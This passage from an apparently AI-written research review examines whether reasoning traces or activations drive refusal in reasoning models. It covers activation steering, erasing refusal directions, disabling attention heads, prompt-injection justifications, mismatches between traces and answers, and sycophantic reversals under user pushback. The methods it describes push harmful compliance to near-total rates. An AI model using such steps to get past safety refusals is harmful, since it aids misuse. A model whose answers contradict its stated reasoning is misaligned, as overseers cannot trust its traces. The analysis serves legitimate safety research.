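In another test, Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the earlier turns showed serious misconduct. Opus 4.5 denied writing those turns in 88% of cases. The test had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct as a control, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour rather than recognizing that it hadn't written the text.

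Open-weight models seem much worse at noticing edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), researchers changed half of the traces that four large models had written for questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. When warned that their reasoning might have been changed, the models usually did only slightly better than guessing, even if the researchers had replaced the whole trace with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than guessing. They were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models'.

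This makes it less likely that the models in Peng and colleagues' experiment recognized the transplanted openings as foreign, although those models were smaller and had a different task. But Opus 4.5 often resisted inserted text without identifying it as foreign, so failing to notice such text doesn't prove that a model treats it as its own.

### Recovering from a bad step

Models usually recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning about mathematics, science and logic. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models, including four of the distilled DeepSeek models that Peng and colleagues used. They changed a reasoning trace at one of five points, for example by adding a wrong step or an invented fact, and had the model continue from there eight times. In most conditions, more than half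 of the continuations were correct for nearly all problems, though models recovered less often from early changes.

The same distilled models followed unsafe openings much more readily, possibly because a calculation error produces contradictions that the model can notice, whereas a misleading description of a request may never conflict with anything later in the trace. The size of the edit probably matters too. von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step after the model had begun its own reasoning, while Peng and colleagues supplied the first 200 words. Their flawed openings caused errors in mathematics as well. The recovery experiment also used problems that every model had already solved.

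Accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, even though the argument stayed intact. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which often come before a correction. Rewording a safety trace could likewise weaken its effect, even if every reason in it remains.

### Changing only the rule

No published experiment appears to change only the policy cited in a refusal trace while keeping the wording of the verdict the same. This would be the closest test of whether the policy argument matters. The analyses described earlier that made GPT-OSS-20B refuse seven harmless requests changed how the requests sounded, so they can't isolate the effect of a rule.

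The most closely related evidence suggests that the quality of a reason often matters little. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, an absurd reason for leaving Einstein off a list worked better than a sensible one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that absurd justifications for complying with harmful requests succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), while rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut their success from 61% to 10%. However, that study placed the arguments in the prompt rather than in the reasoning trace, and it tested only arguments for complying.

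*RFEval* (2026) is a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning into traces. For logic questions, its instructions call for a passage that contains one unsupported link but never states or hints at the answer. The passage can't use "therefore" or "should" to announce a conclusion, and it must end with a neutral description or the next rule to apply. This design is useful because a model that changes its answer can't simply be copying a verdict from the passage.

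A similar test for refusal could use a harmless question about the usual dose of ibuprofen, which the trace would describe as an over-the-counter medicine. One version would cite a rule that allows dosage questions about over-the-counter medicines and forbids them for prescription medicines. The other would swap the two categories. Both would contain the same words and stop before deciding whether to answer. A model that reacts only to safety language should refuse equally often after either version, while a model that applies the rule should refuse more often after the second.

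A difference would be good evidence that the content of the policy matters. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned during training that such questions are allowed, and that training may affect its response more than the rule in its trace does.

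## How internal activations and written reasoning share the decision

Editing a reasoning trace shows how much its text can influence the answer, but the model's activations can influence it too. Researchers have changed the text and the activations in a few experiments, separately and together, and compared the results. The method for changing activations comes from work on chat models that answer without a trace.

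### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models fulfill requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Erasing it barely changed most scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. In a chat model, steering the activations at the start of the answer can determine whether the model refuses. In a reasoning model, steering can also change the reasoning trace, which then influences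 the answer, and a trace written before the steering can counteract it.

One of the steered models declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added direction caused this refusal. If the direction represents refusal itself, the stated reason was probably a post-hoc justification. But Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger". In that case, the steering made the model treat yoga as dangerous, and the stated reason was a fair account of why it refused.

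Later studies found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) identified distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared a direction for refusals based on what the model knows with one for refusals based on safety. Adding either direction to a model's activations generally made it refuse more, strongly in Llama models and weakly in Gemma models, and the two directions led the model to give different reasons.

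### Steering with different traces

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues (not the *First Token Matters* team) applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful prompts that the model normally refuses, and took the direction from the activations at the end of the prompt. They steered the model away from refusal while keeping its original trace, removing the trace, or letting the model write a new one. In the last condition, they turned the steering off and gave the model the trace it had written under steering.

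| Steering | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Written under steering | 94% |
| Off | Written under steering | 48% |

A direction taken from the end of the trace gave 43% with the original trace. With 100 prompts, this is not meaningfully different from 39%.

The traces written with and without steering can differ in several ways at once. Given a request to defame a US president, the model's original trace notes that "the user is asking", considers the ethics, mentions the model's guidelines and plans a polite refusal. With steering, the model begins with "I need to write", picks a president and outlines the article. It drops the ethical argument, but it also takes on the task as its own and drafts much of the answer. In experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, openings that take on the task made the same model more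 likely to comply even without steering.

### Dividing the effect between the two paths

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct and indirect effects, and the same method works for steering. Yang and colleagues did not do this analysis, so the arithmetic below is this report's addition to their results. Y(steering, trace) is the compliance rate for a given combination of steering and trace.

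- total effect = Y(on, steered trace) − Y(off, original trace) = 94 − 0 = 94 points
- direct effect = Y(on, original trace) − Y(off, original trace) = 39 − 0 = 39 points
- effect through the trace = Y(off, steered trace) − Y(off, original trace) = 48 − 0 = 48 points
- interaction = 94 − 48 − 39 + 0 = 7 points

The last formula has the form given in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper on the statistics of mediation.

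The direct effect is the change steering causes when the text of the trace is held fixed. The effect through the trace is the change the new text causes after steering stops. This second effect is 48 points, about half of the total, which is strong evidence that the trace is more than a post-hoc justification on these prompts. The direct effect shows that the trace doesn't determine the outcome alone. On at least 46 prompts, the model complied after its steered trace while steering was on, but refused after the same trace once steering was off.

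The interaction is the part of the effect that requires both steering and the new trace. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain the idea with medical examples. Radiation can damage the gonads, and this damage can cause infertility even after the exposure ends. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so cancer requires both reflux and inflammation. Similarly, a steered trace may lead to compliance by itself, like the radiation damage, or only while the steering continues, like the inflammation.

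The interaction of 7 points is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many prompts needed both changes before the model complied. The model always chose its most probable next token, so each prompt produced one fixed answer in each condition. Provided that the model never complied with a prompt under one change alone but refused it under both together, the 7 is the number of prompts that needed both changes minus the number for which either change alone was enough. If there were no prompts for which either was enough, 7 needed both. If either was enough for all 39 prompts that the model complied with under steering alone, 46 needed both. Finding the actual number would require results for individual prompts.

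The split also depends on how the experimenter steers the model. In the experiments by Zaman and Srivastava, a hint that revealed the answer in the prompt's metadata generally had a larger direct than indirect effect. A subtler hint, which marked the correct options in a set of examples, generally worked more through the trace. Another method of steering might therefore produce figures quite different from 39 and 48.

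The figure of 39 also doesn't measure how far the model had decided before it started reasoning. Yang and colleagues steered at every token, including while the model processed the original trace and while it wrote the answer, so the direct effect includes any change in how the model interpreted its earlier reasoning. The tool-choice steering has the same problem, because the vector also acted throughout the output.

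### How the original trace supports refusal

With steering on, compliance was 70% without a trace and 39% with the original one. The original trace therefore prevented compliance on a net 31 prompts, which suggests that it helped maintain the refusal against the steering. The steered trace raised compliance from 70% to 94%. Compliance under steering differs by 55 points between the two traces, and more than half of that gap comes from losing the original trace's support for refusal.

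Yang and colleagues didn't report how the model behaves with neither a trace nor steering, so we can't tell how much of the 70% steering caused. It probably caused most of it. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models gave their safest answers when made to answer with an empty trace, so removing the trace alone is unlikely to have caused many of the harmful answers.

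Jiang and colleagues' result also shows that traces don't generally protect these models. By default, the same 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to only 46.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts. Yang and colleagues tested only prompts that the model refuses after its usual trace, which favours traces that support refusal. On a broader set of harmful requests, the trace may more often lead the model to comply.

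The evidence doesn't establish that the ethical argument in the original trace accounts for the 31 points. Yang and colleagues noticed that the unsteered traces they read stressed ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but they did not check every trace, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether removing the ethical sentences would increase compliance. The original trace could support refusal through its opening, through a plan to decline, or by putting a lot of unsteered text between the request and the answer. Substituting an unrelated trace of the same length would test the last possibility.

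Some of the original traces contain little argument for refusal. In one about breaking into a company's network, the model mostly discusses methods and mentions the law only briefly. It normally refuses after this trace, but under steering it turned the same material into a list of steps. The 39% may include many cases like this, in which the trace contained little ethical reasoning to counteract the steering.

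The measurements are also fairly rough. The classifier that judged the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50. One answer that the study presents as compliance describes some general methods for disabling antivirus software, then recommends learning about cybersecurity defence instead. Compliance also varied with the network layer where the researchers applied the steering, and they describe the 39% as the highest compliance rate they achieved with the original trace. If the 94% came from a different layer, the calculation combines the effects of two interventions. All the results come from one small distilled model, whose refusals often depend on its opening sentence.

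### Erasing the direction in four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried erasing a refusal direction in their four models, then had the models write new traces and answers. To find such directions, they contrasted requests that a model consistently refused with requests it consistently fulfilled, all from their collection of harmful and borderline prompts. This should isolate refusal better than contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, although the refused requests were probably still more harmful than the fulfilled ones. They took one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace.

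The table shows mean StrongREJECT scores, where 1 is full compliance, on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. The last column shows the share of answers counted as refusals on all 487 test prompts, before and after the researchers erased the direction taken from the trace.

| Model | Score, prompt direction erased | Score, trace direction erased | Refusals on all test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
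| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 38.7% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 29.8% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60.0% → 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 93.4% → 3.5% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the technique works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models without a reasoning trace. Results on the 24 prompts support this, but on the full set, refusal almost disappeared in every model, including the one trained with deliberative alignment.

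GPT-OSS-20B's score of 0.56 also understates the effect of the intervention. With the prompt direction erased, the model failed to finish about 40% of its outputs, sometimes because it repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish, and the researchers scored each of these as 0. The outputs it did finish must have averaged about 0.94, which means the model nearly always complied when the intervention didn't break its reasoning.

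The Llama model's score of 0.29 is hard to reconcile with the 94% that Yang and colleagues report for the same model, since both teams used a direction from the end of the prompt and let the model write a new trace. But they contrasted different kinds of requests and tested different prompts. Yang and colleagues also pushed the activations towards those of harmless requests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues only erased one component. The results evidently depend heavily on these choices, which is another reason not to treat the 94% or the mediation figures as fixed properties of the model.

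The directions taken from the prompt and from the trace were mostly dissimilar, so Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. The model may represent the request differently at the end of the prompt than during its reasoning, so a probe that is accurate at the first token may not detect the signal that matters later.

Erasing the trace direction also reduced performance on most of the harmless tests in mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Some of the added compliance could therefore come from generally worse reasoning. Arditi and colleagues found smaller losses in chat models, but they used mostly easier tests, so the difference may be partly due to the tests rather than the trace. Yang and colleagues didn't report a similar check.

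Steering may be less reliable in distilled reasoning models, whatever behaviour it targets. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested steering directions for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates. A direction that controlled an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a version distilled for reasoning. These biases don't involve refusal, so safety arguments in the trace can't have caused the poor transfer.

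The traces that models wrote without the refusal direction are also hard to interpret. On the drug-laboratory request that GPT-OSS-20B had called "definitely disallowed", the altered model speculated that the user might be a scientist and the laboratory a research facility, and then complied. Its reasoning may have only rationalized a decision that the intervention had already determined. Or the intervention may have made the request seem less harmful, in which case the policy analysis could still have determined the outcome, but from a distorted view of the request.

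### An early signal, a trace and a check between them

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, offers a more detailed account of how the two paths combine. The researchers steered the model and also started its trace with reasoning they had supplied. They identified three separate directions:

- The "harmful" direction reflects how harmful a request seems before the model deliberates. Steering along it shifted behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's other abilities.
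- The "refusal" direction separated refusals from compliance best, yet steering along it tended to trap the model in endless deliberation.
- The "mismatch" direction reflects whether the prompt and the trace fit together. Steering one way made the model comply abruptly, and steering the other way made it doubt itself and reason in loops.

The refusal direction shows why an accurate probe can be a poor guide to causes. It was the easiest of the three to read from the activations but the least useful for controlling the model. GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished outputs in the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues look like the same problem in a smaller model from the same family.

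According to the paper, the early impression of harm and the written reasoning both influence refusal, and the mismatch signal determines whether the reasoning overrides the impression. The main evidence is that the model still refused some harmful prompts when the researchers used either mismatch steering or a harmless-sounding trace alone, but complied when they used both. For these prompts, the new trace had an effect only when combined with steering, which is the kind of interaction in Ikram and VanderWeele's reflux example. The mismatch signal might also explain why models sometimes ignore reasoning that an experimenter inserts, since it would keep the model from relying on a trace that doesn't fit the request.

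The mismatch direction could instead represent something broader, such as uncertainty or a tendency to keep deliberating, which would also cause loops when strengthened and hasty answers when weakened. Its role in ordinary refusals is also uncertain, because a trace the model writes itself will usually fit the prompt. The supplied trace, like other inserted reasoning, also changed more than the argument. If the account is right, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning can change whether it refuses, but a trace with a sound policy argument might have no more influence than one that merely sounds consistent with the request.

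## When the final answer contradicts the reasoning

Even without experimental interference, a reasoning model's final answer sometimes contradicts its trace. The trace may lean towards refusal before the model complies, or contain a plan for a harmful answer before the model refuses. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy analysis determines the outcome, and with the strict post-hoc account, in which one internal state produces a matching trace and answer.

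A contradiction proves that the trace's conclusion did not determine that answer, but it doesn't show that traces never matter. Suppose a model refuses a request 20% of the time after most traces, and 90% of the time after one trace that concludes it should refuse. That trace has a large effect, but one answer in ten will still contradict it because the model samples its answer at random. A trace can also contribute to an answer that contradicts its conclusion. If the model works out a recipe in the trace, concludes that it should decline, and then gives the recipe, it went against the verdict but may have used the steps it worked out in the trace.

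### How often traces and answers disagree

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) counted contradictions in five models, using the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and 500 from the SafeChain dataset. They judged each trace and answer separately.

A judge model read the reasoning trace one sentence at a time, along with the user's question. It labelled a sentence "safety-aware" if the sentence recognised the request as harmful and used that as grounds to refuse, stop or redirect. A passing remark that something is illegal didn't qualify. A second model, Qwen3Guard, judged whether the trace as a whole was free of harmful content. The trace counted as safe if it had at least one safety-aware sentence or if Qwen3Guard found no harmful content in it. Qwen3Guard also judged the answer.

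With r = 1 for a safe trace, s = 1 for a safe answer, and 0 for an unsafe one, the measure is

mismatch rate = share of generations in which r ≠ s

The researchers repeated the test with a harmful opening inserted into the trace. The opening was a fixed phrase about "trying to figure out how to do it" followed by 100 tokens from a small, poorly aligned model. The table gives mismatch rates in percent.

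| Model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, harmful opening | SafeChain | SafeChain, harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

According to the paper's text, the rate rises in every model after a harmful opening, but the table shows a slight fall for the 14-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT.

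We can learn little from GPT-OSS-20B's rate of zero about whether its answers depend on its traces. All its StrongREJECT answers were safe, and 99% of its traces contained a safety-aware sentence, so the two could rarely have disagreed. The Llama model is more informative because only 53% of its answers were safe. If its traces and answers were unrelated, they would disagree about half the time. They disagreed only 23.6% of the time, so they are clearly associated, although some of the association must come from prompts that affect both in the same way.

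Gemma's results are more relevant to the policy analysis. With the harmful opening, 52.1% of its StrongREJECT traces contained a safety-aware sentence, down from 89.1%, but 97.4% of its answers were still safe, down from 99.4%. Gemma could evidently answer many of these prompts safely without writing that the request was harmful.

### How the definition of a safe trace changes the result

The mismatch rate combines both kinds of contradiction. Zhou and colleagues describe an unsafe trace with a safe answer as the more common kind, but their figures for the 14-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT imply the opposite. Let a be the share of generations with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and b the share with a safe trace and an unsafe answer. Then

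share of safe traces = share of safe answers − a + b

At least 65.8% of this model's traces counted as safe, because that many contained a safety-aware sentence, but only 61.0% of its answers counted as safe. So b is at least 4.8 points larger than a. Since the two add up to 26.2 points, b is at least 15.5 and a is at most 10.7.

The researchers also had people check 100 generations from this model. The automated method had found 13 unsafe traces with safe answers and 5 safe traces with unsafe answers, and the people agreed with its classification in 92 cases. Judging errors therefore probably didn't produce most of the mismatches. But 76 of the 100 answers were safe, compared with 61% in the full test, so the sample doesn't show which kind of mismatch is more common overall.

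*Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defined a safe trace differently and used GPT-4o to judge the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT. It found unsafe reasoning with a safe answer in 25.2% of responses and safe reasoning with an unsafe answer in only 1.3%. The total of 26.5% is close to the 26.2% for the larger model, but most of the contradictions are in the opposite direction.

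The models differ, but the definitions alone could produce much of this reversal. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to cook poison into someone's food. In its trace, the model considered types of poison, dosage and ways to hide the taste, then decided to refuse, and did. The paper calls this a "leak", because anyone who can read the trace can read the harmful material. A judge looking for harmful content would record an unsafe trace and a safe answer. Under the one-sentence rule, the decision to refuse would probably make the trace safe and the case consistent. The model's decision never changed, so for the question of what causes refusal, the example isn't a contradiction.

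A model may write in its reasoning trace that it should not help, then plan the harmful answer anyway and comply. Under the one-sentence rule, the trace counts as safe and the answer as unsafe, whereas a judge of harmful content would probably find both unsafe.

Leaks seem to be widespread. Li and colleagues scored the traces and answers of 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, and in every model the traces were more harmful on average. The largest average gap was only 0.028 on a scale from 1 to 5, partly because most responses scored low on most of the twenty kinds of harm. *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth* (2026) found that models which refuse to write fake news may still produce unsafe narratives in their traces. These studies matter for the safety of exposed reasoning, but they don't measure how often a model's answer contradicts the decision in its trace.

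The one-sentence rule also makes long traces more likely to count as safe. If the judge wrongly labels 0.5% of sentences as safety-aware, a trace of 40 sentences has an 18% chance of passing by mistake. Changes of stance, which Ri and colleagues found in 15% to 34% of traces, cause another problem. If a model first rejects a request, then decides to help and complies, the rule records a contradiction even though the answer follows the trace's final position. A trace that doesn't lean towards refusal can also pass just because it contains nothing harmful. Classifying each trace by its last verdict would avoid most of these problems.

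Judges also make more mistakes about traces than about answers. Yun and colleagues compared six automated judges with human labels for 100 responses, and all six were less accurate on the traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o was right about 85% of traces and 90% of answers. If those errors were independent, a set of perfectly consistent responses would show a mismatch rate of 22%:

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.22

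Real errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing response is confusing in both parts. Random errors also wouldn't easily produce a split as uneven as 25.2% to 1.3%. But mismatch rates of around a quarter could still include a lot of measurement error.

### Whether "deceptive" is the right word

Zhou and colleagues call their measure the "deceptive safety alignment rate", but their experiment does not test for deception, which usually means trying to make someone believe something false. The user sees an ordinary refusal when a model plans a harmful answer and then refuses, and sees the harmful answer itself when the model writes a warning and then complies. The measure detects inconsistency between the reasoning and the final answer, which could also come from a late change of course, random sampling or a misjudged trace.

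The researchers, who later train models with rewards for safe reasoning, attribute the mismatches to training that rewards only the final answer. That explanation doesn't fit the two models with the highest StrongREJECT rates very well, because both are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and could at most have inherited the effect from it.

The evidence from activations has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues reduced the models' activations to two dimensions and measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompt, once at the marker that opens the trace and again at the marker that opens the answer. The distance grew from 18.6 to 49.6 in the Llama model, from 8.5 to 59.1 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 15.2 to 64.1 in GPT-OSS-20B. They infer that models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better when they answer than when they reason.

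But for the second measurement, they made the models skip the trace by placing the answer marker straight after the one that opens the reasoning. The comparison therefore shows how the two markers affect the way a model processes the same prompt, and can't show what happens after real reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B also has a large gap but almost no mismatches, so a large gap alone can't cause them. The result does suggest that the start of the answer triggers a separate safety response, which would let the request affect the answer directly, whatever the trace contains.

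### Predicting the answer from the trace

If a model's answers reliably followed its stated reasoning, a careful reader should be able to predict the answers from that reasoning. Chan and colleagues tested this on harmful prompts with distilled DeepSeek models and the s1.1 models. Other researchers had trained the s1.1 models on 1,000 science and mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. In one example, an s1.1 model wrote in its trace that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions.

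For each prompt, the researchers cut the trace after every sentence and had the model answer from what was left. The monitors received the prompt and the trace, and had to predict whether that answer would be safe. The linear probe instead received activations from the last token of the trace so far. The researchers scored each monitor by F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted safe answers that really were safe) with recall R (the share of safe answers the monitor caught):

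F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores on StrongREJECT, as percentages, for traces limited to 500 tokens.

| Monitor | s1.1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| Harmful-content classifier, reading the text | 51.8 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |

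Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller set of 60 cases. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the trace.

The probe's advantage is less general than these scores suggest. F1 depends on the threshold a monitor uses to separate safe from unsafe, while the area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds. By that measure, the probe still led on s1.1-7B, with 73.3 against 58.7 for the best text classifier. On the distilled Qwen model, a text classifier that scored each paragraph separately did about the same as the probe (53.2 against 52.7). On the Llama model, that classifier did better than the probe (61.1 against 54.2).

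Chan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text is often unfaithful. They considered whether it might instead be illegible, but rejected this because the thousands of traces they inspected were in coherent English and no annotator reported trouble reading them. However, a reader can understand every sentence of a trace and still struggle to predict the final answer. If the trace contains both an objection and a plan, the reader has to guess which one this particular model will act on. Many of the traces in the test must also have stopped before the model reached a conclusion.

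The prompt and the trace together determine the activations, so the probe can't have access to a fact that the text left out. Its advantage is that it measures the model's own response to the text, which can depend on wording whose effect no outsider would guess. In the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, "someone is asking me how to" led the Llama model to refuse and "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led it to comply, though neither phrase states a decision. A person might fail to predict either outcome even though the text caused both. If readers predict the answer poorly, that is therefore evidence that the stated reasons are an unreliable guide to it, but much weaker evidence that the trace has no effect on it.

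The probe's accuracy also improved as the trace went on. For s1.1-7B, its F1 score for the final answer rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The outcome was partly predictable before the reasoning began. Chan and colleagues caution that the link between activations and answers may be correlation rather than causation.

### The refusal cliff

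An answer may also depart from the model's earlier inclination at the very end of the trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found the clearest sign of this in models with poor safety records. The probe's estimate of refusal was about as high as in comparable models that do refuse, then fell at the last few tokens, which are the fixed marker that closes the reasoning.

Yin and colleagues looked for the cause among the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the position of the drop, they isolated the contribution of each head and gave it to the probe:

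score of head = Wᵀ Δh + b

Δh is what that head alone would add to the activations, and W and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. A few heads pushed the score strongly away from refusal. The researchers then set the output of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. Disabling about 3% of heads this way brought harmful compliance below 10%. Normally, the two distilled DeepSeek models that they later retrained complied with 19% to 38% of the requests in the same benchmarks.

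We expect the probe's score to rise after this intervention, because the researchers chose the heads that lowered it. The change in the answers is better evidence that the heads matter. But the published results cover only harmful requests, so we can't tell whether the intervention also made the models refuse harmless ones more often. Yin and colleagues warn that the intervention could damage other abilities, and that disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse.

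Like the probes at the start of the trace, this probe may detect harmful content rather than an intention to refuse. The researchers trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused.

It's also unclear that the drop contradicts the written reasoning. The information the heads carry must come from somewhere, and it may come from a plan to comply in the later part of the trace. The cliff would then be where that plan takes effect. This would fit the finding that the drop shrinks and refusals increase when the researchers cut the reasoning short. To test this explanation, they could check whether the cliff is steeper after traces that contain a plan to comply, or block the heads' attention to only the sentences that state the plan.

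### Why one signal drops while another recovers

The cliff seems to conflict with the finding by Ri and colleagues that J(t), the separation between refusals and compliant answers, recovers towards the end of the trace. Both teams tested Phi-4-Reasoning, and their results for it don't conflict because it showed little or no cliff. For models that do have a cliff, the choice of method could explain the apparent conflict.

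The two methods measure different things. Yin and colleagues trained one probe at the final token of a sequence and reused it at every position, so it always measures how strongly the same pattern is present. Ri and colleagues recalculated the average activations of the two groups at every position, so J responds to any difference between them, even if the pattern that separates them changes between positions.

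A falling probe score and a rising J can result from the same change in the model. Suppose half of a model's traces lead to refusal, and every trace has a refusal score of 0.9 shortly before the end. The score then falls to 0.8 in the traces that lead to refusal and to 0.1 in the others. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which looks like a cliff. But the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 0.7, which would raise J unless the variation within the groups grew even faster. The model would be moving from a general recognition of harm, shared by all the traces, to a decision about whether to refuse.

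The fixed probe could also lose the signal if the model represents refusal differently at the end of the trace. Its score would then fall even in a model that was about to refuse, but the models without a cliff have high refusal rates, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The two studies may also measure the end of the trace at different places. Ri and colleagues appear to stop at the last token of the reasoning, whereas the cliff occurs at the closing marker that follows. A test of whether the two measures conflict would apply both to the same generations, up to and including the closing marker, and analyze refusals and compliant answers separately.

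### When the reasoning holds but the answer gives in

A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning on questions unrelated to safety. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models factual questions and then pushed back for eight rounds without offering new evidence. The pushback included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or popular opinion, and suggestions of a wrong answer. In one case, after Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C in a question about tonsils, the user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but told the user it was D.

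For each question that the model first got right and later got wrong, the researchers checked the trace at the first wrong answer. On a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's trace still reached the right answer in 34 of 67 such cases (51%). With reasoning switched off, the figure was 23 of 179 (13%), presumably based on any working shown in the reply. GPT-4o was then given a sample of 100 contradictory traces from two question sets. It reached the same conclusion about 86 of them, found no clear answer in 13, and disagreed about one.

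Li and colleagues infer that reasoning creates the gap between what the model concludes and what it tells the user, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. Switching reasoning on increased the contradictory cases from 23 to 34 and reduced the other first errors, in which the working also failed to reach the right answer, from 156 to 33. The contradictory cases' share of first errors rose from 13% to 51% mostly because there were fewer of these other errors. Overall, reasoning made the model much harder to talk out of a correct answer.

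The researchers also looked at the probabilities just before the model named its choice. In 84% of the contradictory cases, the correct letter was the most likely next token, and its average probability across all contradictory cases was 0.82. They suspect that the user's suggestion overrides the trace late, because the contradictions were concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong option. Chance may also explain some cases. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.9 and the model samples at random, one reply in ten will be wrong even after a trace that supports the right answer, and the researchers selected only the cases where the reply was wrong.

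Forcing the answer to agree with the trace did not solve the problem. When the researchers detected a contradiction, they had the model write a new reply that matched its trace's conclusion. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of these interventions corrected an answer and 56% made one worse. The researchers attribute this to the traces, which by then also discussed the wrong option the user had suggested.

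## What the evidence means for training models to reason about safety

Training a model to reason about safety could improve its refusals in two ways. The model may use its trace to work out each decision, so that better policy analysis leads to better answers (the guidance account). Or learning to write policy analysis may change how the model responds to requests in general, so that it would refuse about as well whatever its trace contained (the disposition account).

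### Telling guidance from disposition

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Constitutional AI is an earlier method that uses written principles to produce training labels but doesn't teach the model to consult those principles before it answers. The two accounts differ on what the chain of thought adds.

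OpenAI gives the guidance account, writing in its paper's introduction that the results suggest reasoning can train models to be "right for the right reasons". The introduction is quoted here as reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*.

A forum commenter, williawa, suggests an interpretation closer to the disposition account, in which the supervised stage has roughly the same effect as keeping the policy in the prompt, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model to follow it. The policy gives the model "conceptual clothes-hangers" for understanding why it should act a certain way. Neither stage requires anyone to inspect the traces, though the model may still need to write them. In williawa's own experiments, a model trained on unfiltered traces still mentioned the relevant rules 80% to 90% of the time.

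Swapping traces between a model and its trained version would help to separate the accounts. Let R(model, trace) be the refusal rate when a model answers after a given trace. Then

- effect of the new traces = R(original model, new trace) − R(original model, old trace)
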